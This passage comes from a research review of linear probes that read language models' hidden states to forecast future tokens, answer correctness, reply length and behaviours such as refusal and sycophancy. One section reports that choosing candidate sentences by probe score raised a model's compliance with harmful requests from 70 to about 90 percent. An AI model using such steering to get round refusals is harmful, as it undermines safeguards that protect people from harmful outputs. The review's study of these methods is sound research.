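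In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) tested predictions further ahead. They had Qwen3-32B, Gemma-3-27B and Llama-3.1-70B continue passages from the Pile, a large collection of text for training language models, and trained linear probes to predict the token k places ahead. They counted a prediction as correct if the right token was among the probe's top five, and compared the probes with a unigram model, which always predicts the most common tokens. Accuracy fell steadily as k grew, and at eight tokens ahead the probes were no better than the unigram model at any layer.

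These probes could have missed a weak signal. A linear probe for Qwen3-32B has one weight for each pair of hidden-state coordinate and vocabulary entry, about 780 million in total, and Ma and Rui trained theirs on only 1,000 passages. Still, the result shows that future words are hard to read from a hidden state, even with greedy decoding, where the prompt determines every word.

### Properties of the whole reply

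In *Emergent Response Planning in LLM*, Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025) asked what a probe can predict about a complete reply. They chose six properties that the reply's first token does not reveal.

| Property | What the model had to do | What the probe predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Answer a general request | Number of tokens |
| Reasoning steps | Solve a math problem in numbered steps | Number of steps |
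| Story character | Add a sentence that introduces an animal | Which of four animals |
| Answer choice | Explain briefly, then pick an option | Which option |
| Correctness | Analyze an exam question, then pick an option | Whether the option is right |
| Factual agreement | Discuss a statement, then agree or disagree | Whether the model's stance is true |

The researchers tested four chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and their base versions. They generated responses with greedy decoding and trained probes, which were small neural networks with one hidden layer, on the hidden states from the prompt. The probes' predictions of response length and number of steps correlated strongly with the actual values for the chat models and more weakly for the base models. All the probes beat random guessing on the other four properties. They also worked on new datasets for the same task, such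 as MATH after training on GSM8K, though less accurately.

Beating random guessing is a weak test, because people could roughly estimate the length of a reply to "Why are oceans important to the global ecosystem?" from the question alone. Dong and colleagues did not compare their probes with a predictor that reads only the prompt, but they did ask each model to estimate the length of its answer before writing it. The base models' estimates had almost no correlation with the actual length. The chat models' estimates were slightly better, but much worse than the probes' predictions. Length forecasts are useful for pricing and scheduling requests.

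Dong and colleagues also applied their probes for the story's animal and the answer's correctness at evenly spaced points along the reply. Accuracy was high at the start, fell in the middle, and rose again toward the end. They suggest that the model begins with an overview of its reply, then works token by token, and finally has enough context to make the outcome clear. But they appear to have reused their earlier probes instead of training new ones for each position. Hidden states in the middle of a sentence differ from those at the end of a prompt, so the dip may partly come from using the probes on unfamiliar inputs. Probes trained separately at each position would show whether the information itself becomes weaker.

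### Why outcomes are easier to predict than words

A property of the whole reply can be predictable even when the exact words are not, because many texts share that property. Suppose a model refuses a certain request 95 percent of the time. Each refusal combines one of three openings, one of four reasons and one of five closing offers, which makes 60 equally likely texts. The other 5 percent of replies comply, in one of 20 equally likely ways. Someone who predicts a refusal will be right 95 percent of the time, but someone who predicts the exact text will be right at most 1.6 percent of the time (0.95/60).

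Entropy measures how much of the uncertainty is about the outcome. The text determines the outcome, so the total entropy splits into two parts:

H(text) = H(outcome) + H(text | outcome)

In the example, the total uncertainty is 6.11 bits, made up of 0.29 bits about the outcome and 5.83 bits about the wording once the outcome is known, with rounding. The outcome accounts for less than 5 percent of the uncertainty, so a probe can forecast it as well as possible without any information about the wording.

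Predicting the token at a fixed distance is harder still, because a small change early in the reply shifts the position of everything after it. "Help" is the third word of "I can't help with that" and the sixth word of "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that". Even with greedy decoding, a probe would have to predict which opening the model produces and every similar choice before the target token.

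This argument works only for properties that most of the likely texts share. A single wrong step can make a long calculation wrong. If the model gets each of a solution's 20 steps right 98 percent of the time, independently of the others, the solution will be correct about 67 percent of the time. The hidden state at the end of the prompt contains no information about which attempts will fail.

Ashok and May found that their probes were slightly less accurate when the model's output was longer. The correlation between output length and accuracy was −0.061, which accounts for less than half a percent of the variation in accuracy. The correlation between input length and accuracy was −0.004. Longer outputs may also come from harder questions, so output length may not be what lowers accuracy.

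### Rhymes and paths

Some tasks make a particular later word predictable. Ma and Rui gave their models the first line of a rhyming couplet, such as "She felt a sudden sense of fright", and the models wrote the second line. The rhyming word came about eight tokens after the line break. Their probes had failed at that distance on ordinary text, but a linear probe at the line break, the last token of the prompt, predicted the rhyming word far better. It also did much better than probes on the tokens that the model wrote next. In Gemma-3, its advantage over a probe at the first generated token grew from 0.11 for the 1-billion-parameter model to 0.38 for the 27-billion-parameter model.

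This could mean that the model has prepared its rhyme before starting the line, or only that the state records the sound of "fright", which is already in the prompt and would let a probe narrow the ending down to words like "night" and "light". To test whether the models use the information at the line break, Ma and Rui used a method called activation patching. They took two prompts whose first lines ended in different words, such as "fright" and "fear", copied a hidden state from the "fear" run into the "fright" run, and checked whether the second line now rhymed with "fear".

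Only Gemma-3-27B changed its rhyme when Ma and Rui replaced the state at the line break. The new line rhymed with the other word up to 63 percent of the time, and the effect was largest at layer 33 of 62. In the same model, replacing the state at the last word of the first line worked well in early layers but much less well from about layer 30. The information that controls the rhyme therefore seems to move from the word to the line break around that layer. Ma and Rui traced most of this transfer to five attention heads, the components that carry information between tokens.

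In Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, the patch at the line break had almost no effect at any layer, even though probes could predict the rhyme there. Replacing the state at the rhyming word did produce the other rhyme, so these models attend back to that word when they generate the rhyme. Patching in zeros or the state from an unrelated sentence at the rhyming word did not produce the other rhyme, so the effect depends on the word, not just on disturbing the state. The main estimates come from only five pairs of prompts, and the effect at layer 33 in Gemma ranged from 40 to 90 percent between pairs. But the difference between models is large, and a second experiment with steering and more data showed the same pattern.

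The Qwen and Llama results give reason for caution about probes on the prompt-final state, because such a probe can accurately predict a later word even if the model hardly uses that state to produce the word.

How far ahead the prompt is informative also depends on the task. Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Planning in Language Models*, trained small models from scratch on text from an artificial grammar and on finding paths through networks. They compressed all the hidden states from the prompt, except those of the last layer, into a single code a. They did the same for the last-layer state at each later position, to get a code b. They then computed the mutual information between the two codes:

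I(A; B) = Σ p(a, b) log [p(a, b) / (p(a) p(b))]

The mutual information between the codes is zero if they are independent, and it grows as one code reveals more about the other. In the grammar task, where tokens depend mostly on their neighbors, the information fell to about a fifth of its starting value within ten tokens. In the path task, where the model received a list of connections and had to write a route from a fixed start to a fixed goal, the information stayed high along the route. On the short routes, the prompt was more informative about the second intermediate stop than about the first, as expected if the model worked backward from the goal.

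The path experiment also shows that the hidden states contain information about more than the answer the model gives. Each network had two correct routes and a decoy that did not reach the goal. On problems the model solved, the prompt's code had more mutual information with the correct route the model did not take than with the decoy. In models with the usual next-token training, the ratio between the two was 7.6 for short routes and 1.45 for long ones. A probe of the hidden states could therefore find a correct answer that the model never gives.

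### How early in the prompt the signal appears

Ashok and May probed successive tokens of questions from CosmoQA, a multiple-choice test of reading comprehension, and accuracy jumped near the end. The order of the prompt partly explains the jump, because a state early in the question can't depend on answer options that come later. The jump could come from the model reading the last pieces of information, or from the model combining them once it has read everything.

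Wong, Nouwen and Gatt (2026), in *When Models Decide and When They Bind*, separated some of these steps by examining the last tokens of multiple-choice prompts. They tested Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-8B on 2,365 school science questions with four options each. Each prompt listed the options and ended with "Answer: (", so the next token had to be a letter. They trained linear probes to predict the winning option from the states at the line break after the last option and at each later token.

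At the line break, the probes predicted the winner well from the middle layers. At the tokens of "Answer: (", they did poorly until the later layers, then improved quickly. Option A was always first in these prompts, so a probe that predicted "A" could have been using either the letter or the position. To tell these apart, the researchers randomly reassigned the letters without retraining the probes. The option texts stayed in the same order, so the first option might now be labeled C.

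At the line break, the probes still found the position of the right option but could not predict its new letter. Near the end of the prompt, in the later layers, they could predict the new letter but no longer the position. The models therefore represent which option to choose before they represent which letter to write. A probe that reads the state too early may learn a rule that works only if the first option is always A.

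Wong and colleagues also used patching to test whether these signals affect the answer. They changed only the part of the hidden state that the four-way probe reads. This had almost no effect on the answer at the line break after the options, but a large effect at the final "(". Earlier, after each option, the models separately represent whether that option is correct, and the researchers could change this representation by editing along a single direction. When they matched options by letter, the edit recovered 75 to 87 percent of the original answer's advantage in Llama and 38 to 45 percent in Qwen. So the models use their evaluations of the options, but the combined signal after the last option does not seem to control the answer directly. Both models are small and had to answer immediately, so a model that first writes an explanation may work differently.

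### Why a hidden state contains information about later text

Language models are trained mainly to predict the next token, so it is less obvious why a hidden state should carry information about anything further ahead. *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* (Wu, Morris and Levine, 2024) compares two explanations. In pre-caching, the model computes something for later tokens even though it is useless for the next one. In breadcrumbs, the features that help with the next token also happen to help with later ones.

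Ordinary training can reward pre-caching, because later tokens attend to earlier ones. When a prediction at token 50 is wrong, training also adjusts the computations that produced the hidden state at token 10. Wu and colleagues removed this part of the training signal, so that each hidden state was trained only to predict the next token, and called the method myopic training. If myopic models do nearly as well as ordinary ones, pre-caching is not very important.

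They first checked that models can pre-cache. In an artificial task, the right answer at some positions was the sum of a complicated function applied to each of the ten previous inputs. A two-layer model could do this well only by computing the function for each input in advance. When every position required the sum, the ordinary model's error was 0.0074, while the myopic model's was 1.26, no better than always answering zero.

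On real text, the difference was small. The loss, which measures how poorly a model predicts the next token, was 3.28 for an ordinary model with GPT-2's architecture and 3.40 for a myopic one. A version that could not use earlier tokens at all had a loss of 5.33. Pre-caching therefore provided only about 6 percent of the benefit of using context, and breadcrumbs could account for the rest. The gap was larger for larger models, among models of up to 2.8 billion parameters.

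Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, found a much larger gap in tiny models trained on children's stories, with a loss of 2.53 after ordinary training and 3.29 after myopic training. Myopic training barely affected how well probes could read grammatical features, so pre-caching seems to matter for something other than simple syntax. Rofin and colleagues also blocked errors at later tokens from training the weights that compute the keys and values of earlier tokens, which Wu and colleagues allowed. This may have made it harder for their myopic models to learn to pass on information at all, which would make the gap larger.

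Rofin and colleagues also tested the two explanations in Gemma 2 2B, an already trained model. They removed one feature at a time and measured how much this changed the predictions of later tokens relative to the prediction of the next one. A high ratio suggests pre-caching. They then trained linear maps to predict tokens up to five places further ahead. The maps tended to use features with low ratios, which mainly affect the prediction of the next token. This supports the breadcrumbs explanation, at least for a small model over a short distance.

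The rhymes in Gemma-3-27B fit pre-caching better. The word after the line break is often something like "and", which hardly depends on the rhyme, yet the model moves information about the rhyme to the line break and uses it from there. This happened only in the largest Gemma model, which agrees with Wu and colleagues' finding that pre-caching grows with model size. But size alone can't explain it, because it did not happen in the larger Qwen and Llama models.

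Breadcrumbs are a natural explanation for refusals, because whether the model refuses already affects its first word. They are a weaker explanation when a probe forecasts a tool call before a reasoning model begins to reason, since the first words of the reasoning need not depend on the call. Chat training may also matter. Dong and colleagues' probes predicted reply length better for chat models than for base models, and the training experiments by Wu and colleagues and by Rofin and colleagues covered only next-token prediction. Repeating the myopic training experiments during chat training would show whether chat training teaches models to prepare for the whole reply.

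## Prompt-final probes compared with probes on generated tokens

Response probes should predict the outcome better than prompt-final probes, because a hidden state at the end of a reply can draw on everything available at the end of the prompt and on every token the model has written since. In most direct comparisons they do, typically by 0.01 to 0.15 in AUROC when they read the end of the answer. In a few, the prompt-final probe does as well or better.

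### Why later states should predict better

Let x be the prompt, r the part of the reply written so far, and Y the outcome, which is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The best forecast from the prompt is p(x), the probability of a correct answer given x. The best forecast from both is p(x, r). A forecaster that sees both can always ignore r, so its average squared error can't be larger:

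E[(Y − p(x, r))²] ≤ E[(Y − p(x))²]

When replies are sampled, any improvement from probing generated tokens comes from the variance between rollouts of the same prompt, which no prompt-final probe can predict. In the earlier example, a model succeeds 80 percent of the time on half of its prompts and 30 percent on the rest, and the best forecast from the prompt has an AUROC of 0.75. If the model opens each reply in one of two equally likely ways, its success rates after the two openings might be 95 and 65 percent on the easier prompts, and 50 and 10 percent on the harder ones. The best forecast from the prompt and the opening together would then have an AUROC of 0.84.

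A model's behavior can depend on how its reply begins. Kortukov, Komorowski and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Future Behaviors in Reasoning Models Enables Better Steering*, sampled ten responses to each prompt in six tests of behaviors such as refusal and sycophancy. For 23 to 88 percent of prompts, depending on the model and the test, some responses showed the behavior and others did not. In one example involving a harmful request, a reasoning model complied about 70 percent of the time when its first sentence began "Okay, so I need to" and about 40 percent of the time when it began "Alright, so I need to". Each rate comes from at most 30 continuations, so the true difference could be much smaller.

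With greedy decoding, the prompt determines the reply, so in principle the reply adds no information. A probe on the generated tokens can still be more accurate than one at the end of the prompt, because the model has done more computation by then. For example, it is easier to check whether a model answers "17 × 24 =" correctly once it has written a number.

### Why real probes sometimes do worse

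The inequality applies to a forecaster that has the whole text and uses it perfectly, while a probe usually gets one vector from one layer. In the middle of a sentence, that vector may mostly reflect the next word. Training does not push the model to copy everything about the prompt into that vector, because later tokens can attend to the prompt directly. The position also matters for fitting the probe, because the last token of a chat prompt is always the same template token, while the last token of an answer may be a name, a number or a period.

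*Detection Without Correction* (2026) compared probes at the end of the prompt with probes at the first four generated tokens in seven small models. For Pythia-1.4B, the AUROC fell from 0.663 at the end of the prompt to 0.580 at the fourth generated token, and for Qwen2.5-7B it fell from 0.630 to 0.601. The p-values for these drops, 0.012 and 0.038, would not be significant after a strict correction for testing seven models. A drop is still plausible, because the first words of an answer are often only an opening phrase such as "The capital of".

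Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, found a similar pattern when they probed every layer at each token from the end of the question to the end of the reply. The signal was strong right after the prompt, weakened as the model wrote, peaked at the tokens that state the answer, and rose again toward the end. This pattern mostly held across four models and ten datasets.

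A fair comparison uses the same prompts and labels at each position and tunes the probes equally, since the best layer for one position may be a poor choice for another. A response probe also has the advantage when the label describes one particular response, such as whether its answer is correct, but a single finished response adds much less information when the label describes the prompt, such as the success rate over ten rollouts.

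### Probes at the end of the prompt and the end of the answer

How much a probe gains from the finished answer depends on the label it predicts. Kossen et al. (2024) found that semantic entropy probes did almost as well at the end of the prompt as at the end of the answer, where AUROCs ranged from 0.7 to 0.95 depending on the model and dataset. Semantic entropy measures how much ten sampled answers to the same prompt differ, so it is a property of the prompt, and the finished answer added little.

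The end-of-answer state also reflected changes in the prompt. When the researchers added a passage containing the answer to each trivia question, Llama-2-7B's accuracy rose from 26 to 78 percent and its mean semantic entropy fell from 1.84 to 0.50. The probe's predicted probability of high entropy also fell, from around 0.9, although the probe had never been trained on prompts with passages.

Orgad and colleagues instead predicted whether each greedy answer was correct, and did not limit answer length. They excluded refusals, which are easy to recognize. Besides the usual positions, they probed the exact answer tokens, meaning the tokens that, if changed, would make a right answer wrong or a wrong one right. In "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city", these are the tokens of "Hartford". In practice, an instruction-tuned model finds them after the reply is complete.

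Singh's *Does the Truthfulness Signal Survive Code-Mixing?* compared probes on the last prompt token with probes on the last answer token, using questions about a supplied passage. It also used greedy decoding. The table shows the English results from that study and the main results from Orgad and colleagues. WinoBias tests whether a model works out whom a pronoun refers to or relies on gender stereotypes.

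| Source | Model | Questions | Last prompt token | Last answer token | Gain | Exact answer token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orgad and colleagues | Mistral-7B | TriviaQA | 0.76 | 0.71 | −0.05 | 0.85 |
| Orgad and colleagues | Mistral-7B | WinoBias | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.00 | 0.92 |
| Orgad and colleagues | Mistral-7B | Math | 0.72 | 0.74 | +0.02 | 0.92 |
| Orgad and colleagues | Llama 3 8B | TriviaQA | 0.77 | 0.81 | +0.04 | 0.83 |
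| Orgad and colleagues | Llama 3 8B | WinoBias | 0.80 | 0.86 | +0.06 | 0.93 |
| Orgad and colleagues | Llama 3 8B | Math | 0.72 | 0.82 | +0.10 | 0.95 |
| Singh | Llama-3.1-8B | English passages | 0.769 | 0.811 | +0.04 | |
| Singh | Mistral-7B | English passages | 0.755 | 0.894 | +0.14 | |
| Singh | Qwen2.5-7B | English passages | 0.771 | 0.837 | +0.07 | |

Probing the last token of the answer worked better than probing the prompt-final state in seven of the nine comparisons. Probing the exact answer token worked better in all six comparisons that included it, by 0.06 to 0.23, with the largest gain in math. Waiting until the last token clearly hurt on Mistral's trivia answers, where the drop of 0.05 was several times the reported variation of less than 0.01 between runs. The exact-answer result for the same questions shows that the information was available in the reply, but a linear probe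 could not read it at the last token.

Part of the gain in Singh's results may come from the grader, which scored answers by their word overlap with a reference. Such graders give lower scores to long answers, and a probe at the end of an answer can detect its length more easily than a probe at the end of the prompt. Singh also tested Hindi and mixed Hindi-English questions. Both probes scored higher on these, with 0.89 to 0.97 for the last prompt token and 0.95 to 0.99 for the last answer token, but these scores are less reliable because the models got few of the questions right. Mistral's answers passed the grader on only 17 of 2,242 Hindi questions, or about six in each of the three test folds.

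*DRIFT* (2026) used GPT-4o as the grader, which makes length less of a problem. It applied the same detection method to the question and to the answer, for models from three families on four question sets. Detection worked better on the answer than on the question in all 12 comparisons, by 0.012 to 0.069, with an average of 0.044.

The gap also depends on the task. For questions about a passage in SQuAD, Miftakhova and Zaytsev report that the best method on the finished answer beat the best pre-generation method by 0.005 to 0.108, depending on the model. The gap was wider on datasets with longer answers or more reasoning. Their soft targets improved pre-generation probes on average but did not consistently improve probes on the finished answer. This would make sense if soft targets describe the prompt, while probes on the finished answer can use that particular answer.

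Part of the late probe's advantage comes from the answer itself. *Two Pathways to Truthfulness* (2026) blocked the attention that carries information from the key words of the question and measured how much a probe's predictions changed. From experiments with 12 models, it concludes that the truthfulness signal comes from the question for some answers and from the generated answer alone for others. A prompt-final probe can't use the signal from the generated answer because it reads the hidden states before the model generates anything.

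### A better probe can matter more than a later token

Mrykhin and Malykh (2026), in *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)*, obtained larger gains by changing the probe than many studies find by changing its position. Their method inserts a few trainable vectors into the language model's input, usually at the beginning, and trains them together with a linear probe while the model's weights stay frozen. With M vectors and d-dimensional hidden states, the method fits Md + d + 1 parameters. For five vectors and 4,096 dimensions, that is 24,577 parameters, compared with 4,097 for an ordinary linear probe.

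At the end of the answer, the method reliably raised the AUROC in eight of nine combinations of Qwen3 model and question set. The largest gain was from 0.755 to 0.868, for the 32-billion-parameter model on TriviaQA. Mrykhin and Malykh then applied the method at the last prompt token, keeping the settings they had chosen for the end of the answer. It still beat the ordinary linear probe at the end of the answer in eight of nine combinations.

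This result shows that an ordinary linear probe misses much of what the frozen model can make available before it answers. Comparisons between positions with a single kind of probe may therefore measure how easy each state is to read as much as the amount of information it contains. The result does not show that the end of the prompt is a better place to probe, because only the early probe had the trainable vectors.

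The method also loses some of the convenience of a pre-generation probe. Because vectors at the beginning of the input change every later hidden state, a system would have to either process the prompt a second time to get the probe's reading or let the vectors influence the reply. Fitting also requires repeated passes through the language model. It took about 85 minutes of GPU time for the 8-billion-parameter model on trivia and about 27 hours for the largest model on math problems.

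### Choosing between two answers to the same question

Orgad and colleagues object to probing the last prompt token because all rollouts of a prompt share the same hidden state there, so a probe on that state can't distinguish a right answer from a wrong one.

An ordinary AUROC hides this limit because it mostly compares answers to different questions. Suppose a test set has 1,000 questions with four sampled answers each, two right and two wrong. That gives 2,000 × 2,000 = 4 million pairs of a right and a wrong answer, and in only 4,000 of them, or 0.1 percent, are both answers to the same question. When questions vary in difficulty, a probe can get a high AUROC just by recognizing the hard ones.

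The within-question AUROC counts only pairs of answers to the same question. *LLM Hallucination Detection via Low-rank Multilinear Decomposition* (2026) reports it for three detectors that score each answer separately, and notes that any method with one score per question gets 50 percent. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, one of the three detectors scored noticeably lower within questions than over all pairs. On TyDiQA-GP, all three scored about the same on both measures.

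Orgad and colleagues tested the same ability by sampling 30 answers to each question and returning the one their exact-answer probe rated most likely to be correct. Accuracy rose on all three tasks. It changed little on trivia questions that Mistral-7B already usually answered correctly, but it rose by 30 to 40 percentage points in some categories where the model gave many different answers, split its answers between a right one and a wrong one, or usually gave the same wrong answer. A prompt-final probe would have given all 30 answers the same score, so its choice would have been random.

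Choosing well among answers doesn't always require hidden states. In *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, Kirin had a probe pick one of four finished answers to each logic question. On 39 questions with both right and wrong answers, it chose correctly 34 times, against 23 expected by chance. A selector that used only simple features, such as length and whether the answer had a final line, chose correctly 35 times. For most of these questions, one of the answers never reached a conclusion, and avoiding it was often enough. In a second set without such answers, the probe chose correctly on 27 of 32 questions and the simple selector on 24, but 32 questions are too few to show a real difference.

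### Reading the first 48 tokens

A probe can also be applied after only part of the reply has been generated. Kirin's main experiment did this with Ouro-RLTT, a 2.6-billion-parameter model that runs its 48 layers four times for every token. The model had to decide from a few facts and rules whether a statement was true, false or unknown. The probe read hidden states from three layers on all four runs, averaged over the prompt and the first 48 tokens of the reply, so unlike most response probes it did not depend on a single token.

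The cutoff was meant to keep the probe from merely checking an answer the model had already given. In an earlier test, Kirin cut each reply just before its final-answer line but found that 56 percent of replies had already stated the correct conclusion. For the new test, Kirin used a program to detect stated answers and set the cutoff at the longest opening in which at least 75 percent of the training replies had not yet stated one. This choice used no information about correctness. The test excluded replies that stated an answer within 48 tokens.

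On the first set of questions, the probe's AUROC was 0.758, while the probabilities of the generated tokens gave only 0.515. But question difficulty explains much of the probe's advantage, since the number of reasoning steps a question needs and the length of its prompt gave 0.686 by themselves.

Kirin therefore generated a second set of 1,164 harder questions and fixed the analysis in advance. On these questions the probe scored 0.683, and a baseline of token probabilities and six facts about the question scored 0.681. Combining them gave 0.734, a gain of 0.053 over the baseline, with a 95 percent interval from −0.006 to 0.109. The baseline used information about which option was correct, which a real system would not have. The gain was about the same when the baseline also included the prompt-final state.

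Comparing two answers to the same question removes the question's difficulty as a factor. The table shows how often the probe scored the correct answer higher. Random guessing would do so 50 percent of the time.

| Test | Pairs | Correct answer scored higher | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic, second set, held-out questions | 73 | 74% | 64–83% |
| Logic, second set, all questions | 237 | 71% | 65–77% |
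| Logic, first set, all questions | 209 | 68% | 60–76% |
| GSM8K math problems | 253 | 53% | 45–61% |
| Logic, another version of the model | 102 | 57% | 46–67% |

Some signal remains within questions on the logic task, but the results for GSM8K and for the other version of the model are consistent with guessing. That version often generated extra answer options in its first tokens, which may have left little reasoning for the probe to read.

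On the logic task, the probe may mainly have detected how early an answer reached its conclusion. In 185 of the 237 pairs, the wrong answer reached its conclusion before the correct one. The probe ranked 76 percent of these pairs correctly, but only 52 percent of the others. A simple classifier on the words of the prompt and the first 48 generated tokens did as well as the probe at comparing answers to the same question, so the text alone contained much of the signal. Kirin ran the timing checks after seeing the main result, so they are only suggestive.

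### Detecting a behavior and predicting it

Experiments by Kortukov and colleagues suggest that a probe trained on finished responses forecasts poorly when applied to earlier tokens. The researchers distinguish detection features, which are present when a text already shows a behavior, from prediction features, which indicate that the behavior is likely later. For example, a probe can learn to detect refusals from phrases such as "I can't help with that", but these phrases need not appear in the reasoning that leads up to the refusal.

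They studied four reasoning models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. The method had three steps:

1. Sample ten responses to each prompt and split them into sentences.
2. After each sentence, sample 10 to 30 continuations and record the share that show the behavior.
3. Train a linear probe to predict that share from a middle layer's hidden state at the end of the sentence.

Each test used 100 prompts to train the probes and another 100 to evaluate them. Across the 24 combinations of model and behavior, the probes correctly predicted whether the behavior was more likely than not in 64 to 91 percent of cases, and 20 combinations exceeded 70 percent. The predicted share was usually off by 10 to 20 percentage points for refusal, prompt injection and sycophancy. For the three multiple-choice tests, the error was around 20 to 30 points.

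Kortukov and colleagues then trained an identical probe on states from only the final answers, which come after the reasoning. It predicted future behavior worse than the earlier probe in all six tests. The gap narrowed in the last third of the reasoning and nearly vanished in the final answer, where the behavior has already happened.

They conclude that models represent detection and prediction differently. A simpler explanation for some of the gap is that sentences in a chain of thought differ in style and content from sentences in a final answer, so a probe trained on one kind may do badly on the other for reasons unrelated to the behavior. Training a probe on the last third of the reasoning and testing it on the first third would show how much accuracy is lost just by moving it. Under either explanation, a probe meant to forecast behavior from the end of the prompt should be trained there,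 on examples labeled with what the model goes on to do.

The prediction probes also captured information that a prompt-final probe can't have. At each step, the researchers sampled ten candidate sentences, scored them with a slightly more flexible probe, and kept the one with the highest or lowest score. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B normally complied with 70.2 percent of the harmful requests. Keeping the lowest-scoring sentences reduced this to 29.0 percent, and keeping the highest-scoring ones raised it to 89.5 percent. The probe could change the outcome only by distinguishing between the candidates, which a prompt-final probe can't do because they all continue the same prompt.

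### What the wait gains and costs

The gap between 0.76 and 0.85 for Mistral-7B's trivia answers gives a sense of how much it can help to wait until the model has generated its answer. If the scores for right and wrong answers follow normal curves with equal spread, and the cutoff wrongly flags 10 percent of right answers, the prompt-final probe would catch 39 percent of wrong answers and the exact-answer probe would catch 57 percent.

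Suppose a service gets 1,000 such questions, the model answers 300 of them wrongly, and each reply takes 500 tokens. Each probe wrongly flags 70 correct answers. The prompt-final probe catches 117 wrong answers, and stopping all 187 flagged requests before the model writes anything saves 93,500 of the 500,000 tokens. The exact-answer probe catches 172 wrong answers but saves no tokens, because the model has already written every reply. Catching the 55 extra errors therefore takes about 1,700 tokens per error, plus the work of a model that locates the answer in every reply. Waiting is worthwhile if preventing a wrong answer is worth more than that computation.

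An end-of-answer probe also runs too late for a chat service that displays text as the model generates it, because the user will already have read the answer. Holding back the text until the probe has run avoids this but delays every reply.

Stopping some answers partway is a compromise between probing before generation and probing finished answers, but it has not yet clearly saved tokens. Kirin simulated a system that started six answers to each of 180 hard logic questions, kept the two with the highest probe scores after 80 tokens, and returned the one with the higher score at the end. This system answered 45.6 percent of questions correctly, compared with 40.6 percent for one that finished three answers and used the same probe to select among them. The interval for the difference ran from −2.2 to 12.2 points, and early selection would have generated slightly more tokens per question (868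 compared with 814).

An early probe may add nothing when a system can generate several complete answers. Kirin built a baseline from the lengths, token probabilities and agreement of four finished answers, along with facts about the question. Adding the 48-token probe to this baseline did not measurably improve decisions about which answers to withhold, on either the logic questions or GSM8K.

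## How much the prompt text and output probabilities already predict

A probe can forecast well just by detecting a question's topic, its length or a year it mentions. In Kazei's question set, for instance, a probe classified questions as being about events before or after the model's training cutoff with 98 percent accuracy. A classifier that used only a few numbers computed from the question's text, such as the year it mentions, was 95 percent accurate.

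To measure what the hidden state adds, researchers train other predictors on the same labels but without access to the state. For a given model, the prompt determines the prompt-final state, so a predictor with the whole prompt and enough computing power could compute the state by running a copy of the model. A probe that beats a text-only baseline therefore shows only that the state helps beyond what that baseline could learn from the available examples, and a stronger baseline may close the gap.

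### The range of baselines

| Baseline | What it uses | What a probe may be detecting if it does no better |
|---|---|---|
| Majority class | Only which outcome is more common | Nothing |
| Length | The number of words or tokens in the prompt | Longer prompts are often harder |
| Word counts (TF-IDF) | Which words and short phrases appear | Topics, names and trigger words |
| Text embedding | A vector from a separate model that represents the prompt's meaning | The general subject and kind of request |
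| Topic and difficulty labels | Human annotations of the question | The category the question belongs to |
| Fine-tuned text classifier | The whole prompt, through a language model trained for this task | Anything a trained reader could infer from the text |
| Another model's hidden states | The same prompt, processed by a different model | Difficulty for language models in general |
| First-token entropy | The model's own probabilities for its first word | How unsure the model is about how to begin |
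| Stated confidence | The model's yes/no answer when asked about its own answer | What the model can already report |

TF-IDF stands for term frequency–inverse document frequency. It counts words but gives rare ones more weight. In its basic form, the weight of a word in a prompt is

weight = (times the word appears in the prompt) × log(N / n)

where N is the number of training prompts and n is the number that contain the word. With 784 prompts, a word that appears once in half of them gets a weight of 0.69, and a word that appears once in only eight of them gets 4.6. Logistic regression then learns how strongly each word predicts the outcome.

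First-token entropy is the entropy of the model's probability distribution over its first output token. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* computes stated confidence from a yes/no prompt as P(Yes) / (P(Yes) + P(No)), using the probabilities of the first token of the reply. Its other two output baselines are the average entropy over up to the first 20 tokens and the share of three sampled answers that agree with the greedy one. Both need generated text, so they can't be used to forecast behavior before generation.

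In *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, a fine-tuned language model that received only the text of the prompt and the first 48 generated tokens predicted correctness about as well as a probe on the hidden states.

### How much the words alone predict

Reuter and Schulze (2023), in *I'm Afraid I Can't Do That*, tried to predict ChatGPT's refusals from the prompt text alone. They sent it 10,000 questions from Quora, labeled the responses with an automatic refusal detector, and trained text classifiers on the questions and these labels. On 985 other questions with hand-labeled responses, a fine-tuned BERT model was right 75.9 percent of the time, and logistic regression on TF-IDF features 73.9 percent.

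These classifiers were only 5 to 7 percentage points more accurate than always predicting compliance, which would have been right about 69 percent of the time. The hand-labeled sample began as 400 sincere questions and 600 that Quora considered insincere, and ChatGPT complied with 93 percent of the sincere ones and 53 percent of the others. The words that most strongly predicted refusal included "trump", "muslims" and "stupid", while "what are" predicted compliance.

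A prompt's words are much more informative when the label describes the prompt itself. In *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026), TF-IDF detected toxic text and jailbreak prompts with AUROCs of 0.90 to 0.98. For sentiment it reached only 0.83, compared with 0.97 for a method based on hidden states, because in phrases such as "not bad" one word reverses the meaning of another. A probe that detects jailbreak prompts with an AUROC of 0.95 may therefore do no better than a classifier that uses only the prompt's words.

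### Kazei's three kinds of question

Kazei built ConfabQA, a set of 784 questions, to separate the model's lack of knowledge from cues in the question's text. If a test combined only easy questions about the past with questions about events after the training cutoff, nearly all the correct answers would be on the older questions, so a probe could predict correctness by recognizing the date.

ConfabQA contains 143 questions about well-known facts from before the training cutoff, 153 about obscure facts from before it, and 488 about facts from after it. They cover science, history, culture and cinema. The obscure facts, such as who won the Academy Award for Best Actor in 1968, were probably in the training data, but the model is likely to get them wrong. Qwen3-1.7B answered 62 percent of the well-known questions correctly, 33 percent of the obscure ones and 20 percent of those about facts from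 after the cutoff.

Kazei compared the probe with four text baselines:

1. TF-IDF on the question's words and word pairs.
2. Numerical features of the text: its length in characters and words, whether it mentions a year and which one, the numbers of capitalized words, digits and commas, and whether it ends with a question mark.
3. The numerical features plus the question's domain.
4. The numerical features, the domain and the question's category, which tells the baseline how hard the annotator expected the question to be.

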